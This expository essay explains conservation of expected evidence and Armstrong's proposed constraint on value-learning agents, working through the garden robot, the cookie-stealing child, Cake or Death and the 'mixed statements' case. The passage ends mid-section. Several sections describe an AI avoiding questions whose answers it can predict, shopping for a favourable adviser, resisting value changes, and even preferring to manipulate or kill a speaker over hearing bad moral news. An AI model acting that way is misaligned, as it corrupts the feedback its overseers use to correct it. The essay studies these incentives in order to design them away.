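# Conservation of Expected Evidence as a Constraint on Agents That Learn Values

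## Learning values from evidence, and the rule that expected evidence cancels out

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about how a Bayesian agent's credences, the probabilities it assigns to claims, can change over time. A Bayesian agent's credences obey the laws of probability, and when it learns something, it adopts the credences it previously held conditional on that thing. The theorem is that, before the agent learns anything, its credence in a claim equals the probability-weighted average of the credences it might end up with. The agent can therefore be certain that an experiment will change its credence, even though the expected change is zero.

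In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) asked whether something similar should hold for an artificial agent that learns what to value. Such an agent can often influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask, wording the question to suit itself, or keeping quiet. Armstrong proposed a design rule under which no action may shift what the agent expects to conclude about values. The rule has the same form as the theorem but not the same proof, and whether an agent obeys it depends on the agent's design.

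### Why an agent might learn its values

The textbook way to give an artificial agent a goal is to write down a utility function, which scores outcomes numerically. Armstrong looks for an alternative because the right function is very hard to write down, and a mistake could have severe consequences. If the agent instead learns its values, the programmers can answer its questions and correct it as it develops, roughly as parents do with children.

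A value-learning agent is uncertain which utility function it should pursue and revises that uncertainty based on what it observes. In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) suggested giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. Each has a probability that depends on the agent's interaction history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a later discussion of the design, the agent chooses by weighing each history that could follow by the chance of bringing it about and by the utility functions that would be probable if it came about.

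Armstrong puts the choice rule in one line:

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \sum_{w} P(w\mid e,a)\ \sum_{u} u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $w$ is a complete possible world, including whatever the agent does and hears in it. $C(u)$ is the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function. The inner sum is the average score that the candidate utility functions give a single world, with each $u$ weighted by $P(C(u)\mid w)$, the probability that it is correct if $w$ is the actual world. The outer sum averages these scores over the worlds that might result from the action. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

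Suppose a robot that looks after a garden is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. One gives 10 points for leaving the grass long as a meadow and 0 for mowing it into a lawn. The other reverses these scores. The robot's credence in the meadow function is 0.7. If it has to act immediately, it will leave the grass alone, because the expected score is 7 for leaving it and 3 for mowing.

It could also ask the owner's housemate, who knows the owner's wishes fairly well. The robot thinks the housemate would answer "leave it" with probability 0.9 if the meadow function is correct, and with probability 0.2 if the lawn function is. So the answer "leave it" has probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and it would raise the robot's credence in the meadow function to 0.63/0.69, about 0.913. The answer "mow it" has probability 0.31 and would lower that credence to 0.07/0.31, about 0.226.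 If the robot follows whichever answer it gets, its expected score is 8.7. It should ask, unless asking lowers its score by more than 1.7 points.

The robot would reason the same way about whether to check the weather forecast before watering, because that calculation isn't specific to values.

### Moral evidence without moral realism

The claim $C(u)$ has a peculiar status because the agent's designers determine what counts as evidence for it. Armstrong takes no position on whether there are objective moral truths, and uses "morality", "motivations", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably. In this usage, a moral fact is any fact that the programmers have made the agent treat as relevant to its values, and moral evidence is any observation the agent is designed to treat as bearing on which utility function is correct. The housemate's answer is moral evidence because the robot's designers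 made it so, and they could have chosen the owner's diary or the phase of the moon instead.

The weight $P(C(u)\mid w)$ therefore describes how the agent actually assigns correctness to utility functions in a given world, which may have little to do with how it ought to. Armstrong notes that a moral realist might prefer to write $P(u)$, the probability that $u$ is right. He does not use this notation because an agent could have almost any motivational structure and ignore the true morality even if one existed. The weights also need not be 0 or 1, since an agent could know every morally relevant fact about its world and remain undecided between two utility functions.

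The weather makes a forecast right or wrong, but for $C(u)$ there may be no such fact behind the agent's rule for turning histories into credences. A designer could tie correctness to something already settled, such as what the owner wanted on the day she left, or to whatever the last person to speak to the robot told it. Both rules produce numbers that look like probabilities, and both fit into the choice rule above.

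### The theorem and its proof

Take a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $O$ that will come out either as $o$ or as its negation $\neg o$. Write $P_O(h)$ for the credence the agent will have in $h$ once it has made the observation. Armstrong's proof runs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\big(P_O(h)\big) &= P(h\mid o)\,P(o) + P(h\mid \neg o)\,P(\neg o)\\
&= P(h\wedge o) + P(h\wedge\neg o)\\
&= P(h)
\end{aligned}
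$$

The first line holds because a Bayesian's credence in $h$ after seeing $o$ equals its current credence in $h$ conditional on $o$. The second line is the definition of conditional probability. The third holds because exactly one of $o$ and $\neg o$ is true, so the probabilities of $h \wedge o$ and $h \wedge \neg o$ add up to the probability of $h$.

The robot's credence in the meadow function goes to 0.913 with probability 0.69 and to 0.226 with probability 0.31, so the average is 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, the same as its starting credence. The credence can rise by about 0.213 or fall by about 0.474, but the rise is more than twice as likely, and each change multiplied by its probability comes to 0.147. Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry, derives this balance in general. A high probability of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low probability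 of strong evidence in the other. So if hearing "leave it" would count in favour of the meadow, failing to hear it must count against. If the robot expected to finish at 0.9 whatever the housemate answered, its credence should already be 0.9.

Statisticians know the result as the law of total expectation, or of iterated expectations: $E[Y]=E\big[E[Y\mid X]\big]$. Conservation of expected evidence is the case where $Y$ is 1 if $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $X$ is the observation. (Armstrong traces the newer name to a post on the blog LessWrong.) Some readers have complained that this is an old result under a new name, and that it needs only the axioms of probability and nothing specifically Bayesian. The axioms are enough for the last two lines of the proof, but the first line also assumes that the agent updates by conditioning. The axioms govern the credences an agent holds at one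 time, so without that assumption they don't connect what it now thinks conditional on $o$ to what it will think after seeing $o$.

Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from "Belief and the Will" (1984), is a close relative of the theorem and predates its name. Roughly, the principle is that an agent who knows what its future credence will be should have that credence now. In symbols, $P(h\mid \text{my later credence in } h \text{ is } c)=c$. Averaging over the possible values of $c$ gives the equation just proved, and Armstrong describes conservation of expected evidence as essentially the probabilistic version of the principle.

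Reflection differs in status from the theorem, though. It demands that agents, as Briggs puts it in *Distorted Reflection*, treat their future selves as experts, which future selves not always are. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that the critics' counterexamples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Even if Ulysses knows in the morning that by the afternoon he will think it wise to steer for the rocks, he shouldn't think so yet. Such cases count against reflection as a universal demand but don't affect the theorem, because a man under the sirens' spell isn't conditioning on evidence.

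More ordinary failures work the same way. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow describes someone who prints the case for a claim in a clean, bold font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans, knowing that this will sway him. Another person asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, counting on having forgotten the request by then. Both can predict which way their opinions will move. The first person's later opinion goes further than his evidence supports, while the second person has lost a relevant piece of evidence because she no longer remembers making the request.

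### Biased inquiry, and knowing what one has learned

The proof also assumes that the agent learns $o$ if $o$ is true and learns $\neg o$ if $o$ is false. A good deal of recent philosophy concerns this assumption, even though it looks obvious.

Salow imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He might try to inquire in a way that mostly turns up good news. Derek Parfit had similarly suggested that a person who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if the expected support for the claim afterwards is higher than its current support, and argues that nobody can knowingly conduct such an inquiry. A reader who picks up a creationist book already expects it to contain facts that are awkward for evolution. If they turn out less awkward than expected, the reader should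 become more confident of evolution. Similarly, if a friend has been told to report only good news, the friend's silence is evidence that the news is bad.

Choosing when to stop gathering evidence doesn't help either. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted towards heads, and someone keeps tossing it until heads outnumber tails. Heads will certainly take the lead at some point, but if that happens at fifty heads and forty-nine tails, the result is evidence that the coin is fair.

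All of this requires that the inquirer can tell what evidence she has. Salow calls this requirement the access principle: if something is part of your evidence, your evidence entails that it is, and if something isn't, your evidence entails that it isn't. Many philosophers reject the principle. They hold that if someone looks at a red wall in good light, her evidence includes the fact that the wall is red, but if she looks at a white wall under a red lamp, her evidence includes only the fact that it appears red, and she has no way of noticing that the wall's being red isn't part of her evidence.

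Salow describes how, on this view, he could expect to become more confident that he is popular. He asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. Suppose his credence that he is popular starts at 0.5. If he is popular, he looks at the wall, learns that it is red, and his credence rises to 1. If he isn't, he learns nothing relevant and his credence stays at 0.5. His expected credence after looking is therefore 0.75, which violates conservation because it is higher than the 0.5 he started with.

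A second scheme uses an unmarked clock, which he can read only to within a minute either way. The friend sets the hand to 53 if he is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If the hand is at 53, he can't rule out any of the three settings, so his credence that he is popular stays at 0.5. If it is at 52, he can rule out 54, which accounted for half the probability that he was unpopular, so his credence rises to two thirds. The same happens at 54. His credence afterward averages about 0.58, and it rises only when he is unpopular.

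Salow thinks it is obvious that neither scheme would work, and concludes that the access principle must be true after all, while admitting that this is radical. Under the usual Bayesian idealisations (no forgetting, finitely many possible bodies of evidence, and no uncertainty about what each body of evidence supports), the access principle rules out biased inquiry, and any counterexample to the principle could be used to construct a biased inquiry.

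Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, accepts the connection but reasons in the opposite direction. Das argues that if perception can deliver facts about the outside world, and conditioning is the right way to update, then rationally biased inquiries are possible. Das uses "biased" more strictly than Salow does, for an update that is guaranteed to raise a credence. In Das's example, an agent will both look at and smell a wall. She is nearly sure that it is red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a small chance that it is white under a red lamp, and an equal chance that it is ordinary wood perfumed with sandalwood, but she knows that the two tricks cannot occur together.

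| The wall | Credence beforehand | What her evidence leaves open | Later credence in "red and sandalwood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, sandalwood | 0.99 | Only the truth | 1 |
| White, sandalwood | 0.005 | Sandalwood, of either colour | about 0.995 |
| Red, ordinary wood | 0.005 | Red, of either wood | about 0.995 |

Her credence goes up in every row. Das then offers her either a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and sandalwood, or a sure payment of 0.9925. At a credence of 0.99, she prefers the sure payment. But she knows in advance that she will prefer the bet after looking, whatever she sees. By her current credence the bet is the worse choice, so she expects to do better by deciding before she looks, even though she pays nothing to look.

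That is a serious drawback, but not every view that gives up conservation has it. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) argues that when evidence is ambiguous, so that the rational response to it is not obvious, a person can rationally predict which way her opinions will drift, even though she expects each step to make her more accurate. Which of these principles to give up is still disputed.

This problem probably matters less for a value-learning agent of Dewey's kind than for people. The agent's evidence is its interaction history. Exactly one history occurs, and the agent knows which one if it can read its own record, so the possible bodies of evidence partition the possibilities, as the proof requires. The problem would return if the designers made the agent certain that the wall is red whenever its camera reports red, since the camera can be wrong. They can avoid this by making the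 agent certain only of the camera's report. The agent then needs sensible prior credences about how often cameras are wrong, which the designers have to supply in any case.

### Pulsars, cookies and the agent's own choices

Salow and Das both leave out another kind of case, in which the agent's own action bears on the hypothesis. Salow's example is the claim "I will develop lung cancer", for someone deciding whether to smoke. Smoking changes the probability of the claim, but there is nothing strange about the inquiry. A philosopher of evidence can therefore set such cases aside, but they present most of the difficulty for an agent that learns values.

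Armstrong explains the point with pulsars, the spinning remnants of dead stars. Nobody can change what they should expect to find out about how many pulsars the galaxy had last year, but a sufficiently powerful being could change what it should expect about next year's number by building or destroying pulsars. Similarly, Armstrong's decisions strongly affect what one should expect him to do in the next ten seconds.

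To see where this enters the proof, put the action $a$ into every term. The same three lines then give

$$E\big(P_O(h)\mid a\big)=P(h\mid a)$$

For any given action, the possible gains and losses relative to $P(h\mid a)$ still cancel, but $P(h\mid a)$ equals $P(h)$ only if the hypothesis is independent of the action. A being that plans to blow up pulsars expects fewer of them than if it planned to build them, which is consistent with the laws of probability.

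Whether the garden robot can influence which utility function is correct depends on what makes a function correct. If the correct function is whatever the owner wanted on the day she left, it is already fixed, like last year's pulsars, and asking the housemate can only reveal it. If it is whatever the housemate happens to tell the robot, it is not yet fixed, like next year's pulsars, and the robot can influence it.

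Armstrong's best-known illustration is a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child gets its morality mainly from its parents, and strongly suspects that any parent would say, if asked, that stealing cookies is wrong, so it takes the cookie without asking. Armstrong presented this as a breach of conservation for moral evidence, arguing that if the child knows what the answer would be, that should be equivalent to having asked.

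Some readers saw the point at once, but others were puzzled because the agents in Armstrong's examples seemed to be ordinary Bayesians, and a Bayesian cannot violate a theorem that holds for all Bayesians. Armstrong took the blame for the confusion and replied that both groups were right.

The child can be coherent. Suppose its utility is 0 for leaving the cookie alone, 1 for taking it when no one has forbidden it, and −1 for taking it after a parent has said no. The child expects a refusal if it asks, and can then get at most 0, so it maximises expected utility by taking the cookie without asking, which gives it 1. Armstrong grants that these are acceptable utilities to have over possible worlds.

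The puzzle goes away once we separate two claims. The first is "my parents would forbid it if I asked". The child's credence in this is close to 1, and the child doesn't expect asking to change it, as the theorem requires. The second is "taking this cookie is wrong". On the child's scoring, this is true only in worlds where a parent has refused, so its probability is close to 1 if the child asks and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem doesn't apply to this second claim because it assumes that the claim's truth is independent of the child's choice to ask.

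The child violates a further requirement, which Armstrong openly adds, that values should not depend on many of the contingent things they could in principle depend on. An agent could coherently hold that stealing cookies is wrong if and only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars, but that isn't what anyone means by having learned a value. Armstrong puts "stealing cookies is wrong if and only if I ask about it" in the same class.

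The child may not be a good example. A commenter suggested that the child has no moral uncertainty and is responding to punishment, because parents are lenient when they can't be sure a child knew the rule, and asking removes that doubt. On that reading, the −1 is mostly a penalty for open defiance. Armstrong agreed that the example was imperfect but defended it as easy to understand. A parent's "no" might also make an act wrong that was not wrong before, in which case it would be proper for the act's value to depend partly on whether the child asks.

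Armstrong also remarked that conservation would hold automatically for values if morality were real and objective. Another reader answered that this conflicts with the pulsar example, and proposed "real, objective, and immutable". The amendment seems right, because next year's pulsar count is real and objective, yet a powerful enough agent could still change it. The property that matters is that the agent's actions do not affect the fact. This requirement is weaker than Armstrong's general complaint about contingent values would suggest, since an agent that took stealing to be wrong if and only if last year's pulsar count was even would meet it.

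## How an agent can gain by steering what it learns, and the constraint that forbids it

Armstrong's argument for a constraint on value learning starts from a puzzle called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent can either bake one cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know which is good. It gives probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions: $u_c$, which scores 1 point per cake and nothing for deaths, and $u_d$, which scores 1 point per death and nothing for cakes. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which is good without losing any points, and it will accept the answer completely.

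Armstrong shows that, contrary to expectation, the agent may refuse to ask, either because it scores the future wrongly or because it already knows what it would be told.

### Judging later choices by present values

Suppose the agent can't predict the answer. If it stays silent, it will cause three deaths, because at even credences three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and one cake scores only 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and then bake one cake, or to hear "death" and then cause three deaths.

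A naive agent scores both of these futures with the 50-50 mixture it holds now. It values the one cake at 0.5 and the three deaths at 1.5, so asking is worth their average, 1. Silence is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

But once the agent has heard "cake", it will value the cake at 1, and once it has heard "death", it will value the three deaths at 3. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier account of the puzzle, calculates the expected value of asking with the credences the agent will hold after each answer. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

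The mistake is easy to make because it changes the notation only slightly. The weights in the choice rule, $P(C(u)\mid w)$, depend on the world. A common variant replaces them with $P(C(u)\mid e,a)$, which depends only on the evidence so far and the action. As long as the agent can't predict the answer, the variant gives both functions a weight of 0.5, even in the part of the sum for the world where the programmer says "cake". Armstrong notes that some papers, including Dewey's, mix the two forms.

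An agent with this flaw tends to resist any change to its values, because it expects that a later self with different values would make choices that are poor by its current ones. Such resistance isn't always a mistake. A person offered a drug that would make her enjoy killing should judge the offer by her current values. But the programmer's answer is moral evidence for the agent, so it makes little sense for the agent to judge what it learns by the credences it held before learning it.

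### Declining to hear a known answer

Scoring each future correctly doesn't get rid of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake", with everything else unchanged. If the agent asks, it will certainly bake one cake, which it values at 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5, and it causes three deaths, which it values at 1.5. Since 1.5 is higher, the agent doesn't ask and kills three people, even though it knows the programmer would have told it to bake the cake.

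Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version. The agent already scores each future by the credences it will hold there, so the earlier correction changes nothing. Its credences change when it hears the answer, but not when it knows what the answer would be. The child who takes the cookie without asking does the same thing, which Armstrong likens to plausible deniability.

The agent can also have an incentive to ask. If it could make three cakes or one death, and still knew that the programmer would say "cake", silence would be worth 1.5 points and asking would be worth 3. The agent would sacrifice up to 1.5 points to get the confirmation, and Armstrong warns that such sacrifices could include very painful effects on people. This is odd because the agent bakes three cakes whether or not it asks, and an ordinary inquirer would give up nothing for an answer that couldn't change what she did.

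One reader of *Cake, or death!* doubted that the sophisticated version was possible, because an agent that knows the programmer will say "cake" would seem to know already that it is in the world where "cake" is the right answer. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, where the programmer says nothing. The reader had been using a different notion of a world, common in decision theory, in which a world specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might choose. The programmer's readiness to say "cake" is then part of the world whether or not anyone asks, so the puzzle seemed to the reader to disappear. It does disappear if the designers tie correctness to what the programmer would say, but it remains if they tie correctness to what the programmer actually says.

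### The constraint

A ban on all changes of value would stop the agent from learning anything. What the agent exploits in the sophisticated version is that it can predict the direction of the change and can choose whether the change happens. Armstrong's remedy is to require, for every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$E\big(P(C(u))\mid a\big)=P(C(u))$$

The right-hand side is the agent's present credence that $u$ is correct. The left-hand side is the credence it expects to end up with if it takes action $a$. In the notation of the choice rule, that is

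$$E\big(P(C(u))\mid a\big)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid e,a)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

Armstrong calls this requirement conservation of expected ethics. The agent may ask when it can't predict the answer, because its credence in $u_c$ is then equally likely to go to 0 or to 1, and the average is still 0.5. If the agent knows that the answer would be "cake", asking is certain to raise its credence from 0.5 to 1, which violates the requirement. To comply, an agent that knows this must already have credence 1 in $u_c$. It then bakes one cake and scores 1 whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

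The present credence is a slightly awkward yardstick, because it can depend on what the agent plans to do. In the sophisticated version, an agent that is sure it will stay silent has a credence of 0.5 in $u_c$, so silence passes the test and asking fails. If the same agent were sure it would ask, its credence would be 1, and silence would be the action that failed. In 2014 Armstrong objected that the rule gave too much weight to the default action, since inaction is also an action, and gave a version that compares any two actions $a$ and $b$ directly:

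$$E\big(P(C(u))\mid a\big)=E\big(P(C(u))\mid b\big)$$

If every action passes the first test, then every pair of actions passes the second. The converse holds if the agent's present credence is the average of the credences it expects to have after each action, weighted by its probability of taking that action. Under that condition, the two tests accept the same designs, but the second doesn't require treating silence as the default and asking as a departure from it.

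Neither version specifies what the shared credence should be. An agent that ignored its programmer and stayed at 0.5 forever would satisfy both. Another reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested that an agent that doesn't ask should use the credence it would expect to have after asking. This works with a single programmer, but the reader pointed out that with several advisers it is less clear which case to copy the credence from.

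A 2016 variant of the puzzle illustrates that difficulty. The agent can ask Happy Harry, who will say "cake", or Gory Gertrude, who will say "death", and there are a hundred Harrys but only one Gertrude. With one cake or three deaths available, asking a Harry is worth 1, asking no one is worth 1.5, and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so an unconstrained agent seeks out Gertrude. The constraint requires the agent to expect the same credence whomever it asks. Giving each person equal weight would put its credence in $u_c$ at 100/101, but a designer with reasons to trust Gertrude could choose a much lower figure and still satisfy the constraint.

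### An earlier principle about desires

Philosophers had already discussed something similar. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He writes $Des_t(X)$ for how desirable a person finds $X$ at time $t$, all things considered, and proposes that

$$Des_{1}(X)=E_{1}\big(Des_{2}(X)\big)$$

whenever time 2 is later than time 1. He calls this desire reflection, by analogy with the corresponding principle for credences. It doesn't forbid foreseeable changes of taste. A note in *No Regrets* explains that someone may like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. What she may not do is prefer today to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch, while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer to receive an orange.

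Arntzenius supports the principle with a story about a juice stand. By default, a man gets orange juice every morning. Today he would pay 10 cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead, but he knows that tomorrow he would pay 10 cents to change the order back. If he makes both trades, he is 20 cents poorer and gets the orange juice he would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that the man could foresee this and decline the first trade, but still finds it worrying that the man's desires would switch predictably.

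The rest of Arntzenius's argument requires only a weaker principle: updating on evidence should not by itself produce violations of desire reflection. He asks us to imagine a friend who has our utilities and initial credences but then learns something more. The friend may advise us but may not tell us what he has learned. Surely we should take his advice. A future self who differs from us only in having more information is in the same position as the friend, so we should trust her assessment of our options too.

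Armstrong's first definition of the sophisticated problem is almost exactly a violation of desire reflection. Under this definition, the problem can arise when the agent's present value for some action differs from the value it expects to assign to it later. Armstrong later remarked that conservation of expected ethics is roughly Arntzenius's weaker principle. The match is only rough because Armstrong's equation conserves the agent's credences in utility functions, while Arntzenius's conserves the desirability of its options. One can be conserved without the other, as the mixed statements below will show.

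Arntzenius also notes that it may make no sense to say that something is as desirable at one time as at another, so he requires only that some permissible choice of scales satisfy the equation. Value learning has a similar problem with units. Cake or Death assumes that one cake under $u_c$ is worth as much as one death under $u_d$. If each death scored 0.25 under $u_d$ instead of 1, three deaths would score 0.75, and an agent at even credences would bake the cake without asking, at an expected score of 0.5. If it knew that the programmer would say "cake", asking would raise the score to 1, so the agent would now have an incentive to ask the question it had been avoiding. Conservation of expected ethics removes both incentives without requiring anyone to settle how many deaths under one function equal a cake under the other.

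### Why the agent still wants to learn

The constraint takes away an agent's incentive to steer but not its incentive to ask, and it would be of little use if it took away both. A result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that the incentive to ask remains. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes this result as a proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and traces its forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

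Let $o$ range over the possible observations, $h$ over the states of the world, and $x$ over the available acts, with $x(h)$ as the payoff of act $x$ in state $h$. Good's theorem then comes down to

$$\sum_{o}\max_{x}\sum_{h}P(h\wedge o)\,x(h)\;\ \ge\;\ \max_{x}\sum_{o}\sum_{h}P(h\wedge o)\,x(h)$$

On the left, the agent observes first and then picks the best act for each observation. On the right, it picks one act to cover all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act for every observation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total net income. If it gives each state the tax regime that works best there, the national total will be at least as high as under any single regime.

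Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives another proof, which connects the theorem to conservation. Let $p$ be the agent's credence in $u_c$. With one cake or three deaths available, the best it can expect from acting is

$$V(p)=\max\{\,p,\ 3(1-p)\,\}$$

$V$ falls from 3 at $p=0$ to 0.75 at $p=0.75$, where cake and death are equally good, and then rises to 1 at $p=1$. The graph is convex, which means a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. So if the agent's possible future credences average to its present credence, the average of $V$ over them is at least the present $V$.

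When the agent can't predict the answer, asking moves $p$ from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which raises $V$ from 1.5 to an average of 2. A weak hint that moved $p$ to 0.4 or 0.6 would gain the agent nothing, because it would cause three deaths either way. $V$ would be 1.8 or 1.2, which average 1.5. In the sophisticated version, asking moves $p$ from 0.5 to 1 with no balancing chance of a move towards 0, so $V$ falls from 1.5 to 1.

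Armstrong concludes that an agent under a suitable constraint won't avoid learning that takes no time or resources, and will seek information about its values only to make better decisions. The graph also shows why the second part holds. If the agent had only one act available, $V$ would be a straight line, and learning would leave the average of $V$ unchanged. So an agent that couldn't affect anything would be indifferent to changes in its values.

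The convexity argument in Skyrms's proof shows that the agent will, on average, think better of its prospects after learning. But the agent can judge this an improvement now only if it also trusts its later credences. Skyrms secures that trust in a further step, using a form of van Fraassen's reflection principle. Salow's unmarked clock shows what can happen without that principle.

Ahmed and Salow offer a person looking at the clock two bets, each costing 60 cents. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and the other if it is at an even number. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the bet on odd and also loses. She should therefore prefer not to look, even though looking leaves her credence unchanged on average. Her credence in "odd" starts at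 one half and moves to one third or two thirds with equal probability, which averages to one half.

Armstrong's choice rule supplies the missing trust because it scores each world by the credences the agent holds in that world. When the agent works out what learning is worth, it therefore always treats its later credences in utility functions as correct, whatever caused them to change.

Other assumptions of Good's theorem help explain what goes wrong in the two versions of Cake or Death. Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the agent expects to choose well after the experiment. His counterexample is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. The naive agent sees its later self as a little like this loser, because in half of the futures where it asks, it will bake one cake even though causing three deaths would be better by its present values.

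Good's proof also assumes that observing doesn't change anything that the success of later acts depends on. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks one last time whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Similarly, because the sophisticated agent's credences are tied to the spoken answer, asking changes which utility function counts as correct, and so changes what three deaths are worth.

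The guarantee also depends on the decision theory. Good used Leonard Savage's theory, in which acts don't change the probabilities of the states. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on how good the outcomes are likely to be given that the agent performs it, so an act can score well just because it is a sign of something good. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails for this theory. In his example, an experimenter who predicts people's choices fairly well has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expected the subject to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. If she offers a free look inside before the choice, the evidential decision theorist will presumably decline. He knows that whatever he sees, he will then take both the box and the thousand dollars, and that this would be evidence that the box is empty. Armstrong's rule weights worlds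 by $P(w\mid e,a)$, and he deliberately sets aside the philosophy of such probabilities. If they are interpreted as in evidential decision theory, the agent might avoid free information even if its values are well-behaved.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in its presuppositions. For an agent like the one in Cake or Death, the relevant presuppositions are that the question is free, that asking does not change the correct utility function, and that the agent will act on what it learns.

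*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the idea from facts to values. It considers an agent that can work out more precisely what it cares about before it acts. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. The option "divide the orange" had included both a good division, in which the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind, and a bad one.

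London and Mohseni prove that for a single agent, splitting up its best option in this way has strictly positive expected value if the agent is uncertain what it will find. Their proof assumes that deciding to reflect carries no information of its own, and that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection. The second assumption amounts to desire reflection. So a conservation principle plays much the same role for reflection on values as for evidence about them. It removes any expected gain or loss from a shift in valuation alone, but the agent can still gain from being able to choose better.

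### "The moral option is the hard one"

The graph of $V$ applies to an agent that knows how many cakes and deaths it can produce. Armstrong found that conservation of expected ethics no longer protects the agent when it is also uncertain about these numbers.

Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard option. It doesn't yet know which option is which, but it will find out before it acts. Its credence in each utility function is still 0.5, so it expects to make three of the easy option and value each at 0.5, for a score of 1.5. Now a reliable source tells it that the moral option is the hard one. Once it finds out which option is hard, it will know that option is the moral one and make one of it, for a score of 1.

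| Good option | Easy option | Probability before | Probability after hearing "the moral option is the hard one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Cake | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cake | Death | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Death | Cake | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Death | Death | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to 0.5 both before and after the agent hears the sentence, and so do the last two. The agent's credence in each utility function therefore hasn't changed, and conservation of expected ethics is satisfied. Armstrong nevertheless concludes that if the agent expects to hear this sentence, it will try to avoid hearing it, and that if it expected to hear that the moral option was the easy one, it would be desperate to ask. He calls such sentences mixed statements because they combine a claim about values with a claim about facts.

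The announcement lowers the agent's conditional credence that death is good, given that death is easy, from 0.5 to 0. Arntzenius had noticed in a different setting that a person's conditional credences may not be conserved on average even when their unconditional credences are. This case would violate his own principle, because an agent that expects the announcement can foresee a fall in the desirability of one of its options. The plan "make whichever is easy" is worth 1.5 to the agent before the announcement and nothing afterwards.

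In Armstrong's first version of this case, from 2014, the agent had one attempt to produce either a cake or a death. It was certain to succeed at the easy task but had only a 0.1 probability of succeeding at the hard one. If it learned nothing more and picked at random, its expected score was 0.275. Once it overheard that the hard task was the moral one, its expected score could not exceed 0.1, whatever else it learned. Armstrong suggested that it would rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker than heard this.

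One reader objected that this argument confuses getting bad news with having a reason to avoid it. Suppose an agent thinks an action is equally likely to yield a utility of 0.1 or 1, and someone it trusts tells it the figure is 0.1. Its expected utility drops, but it doesn't wish it had stayed ignorant, because ignorance wouldn't have made the action better. Armstrong answered that value-learning agents don't work like this, and that their credences in mixed statements don't obey conservation of expected evidence unless the designers explicitly build this in.

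The arithmetic of the 2015 version shows that both of them have a point. If the four rows of the table are equally likely and the source is reliable, the agent should think the source as likely to say "easy" as "hard". After "easy", it will make three of the good thing and score 3. After "hard", it will make one and score 1. The expected score is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 if the agent asks and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it should prefer to ask. The fall from 1.5 to 1 happens only when the answer is "hard", and we can't tell from that fall alone whether the agent should ask.

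The agent will avoid the question only if it expects to hear "hard" but its beliefs about which option is good don't reflect that expectation. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to that answer. Asking is worth $3(1-q)+q$, or $3-2q$. If the agent's credences are spread evenly over the four rows, silence is worth 1.5, so it will avoid the question whenever $q$ is above 0.75. But an agent that trusts the source and expects to hear "hard" with probability $q$ should already believe with probability $q$ that the good option is the hard one. For that agent, silence is worth the larger of $3(1-q)$, from making the easy thing, and $q$, from making the hard one. Neither is more than $3-2q$, so it never gains by avoiding the question. At $q=0.9$, for example, asking is worth 1.2, while silence is worth 0.9 to this agent and 1.5 to the one with evenly spread credences.

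The mixed case and the sophisticated case both arise because an agent can know what it would hear without believing it. In the mixed case, this can happen even when the agent's credence in every utility function doesn't change, so a test that checks only those credences won't detect it.

### The conditional constraint and its limits

Armstrong's answer is to require conservation under every factual supposition. For every utility function $u$, action $a$ and fact $h$,

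$$E\big(P(C(u))\mid h,a\big)=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

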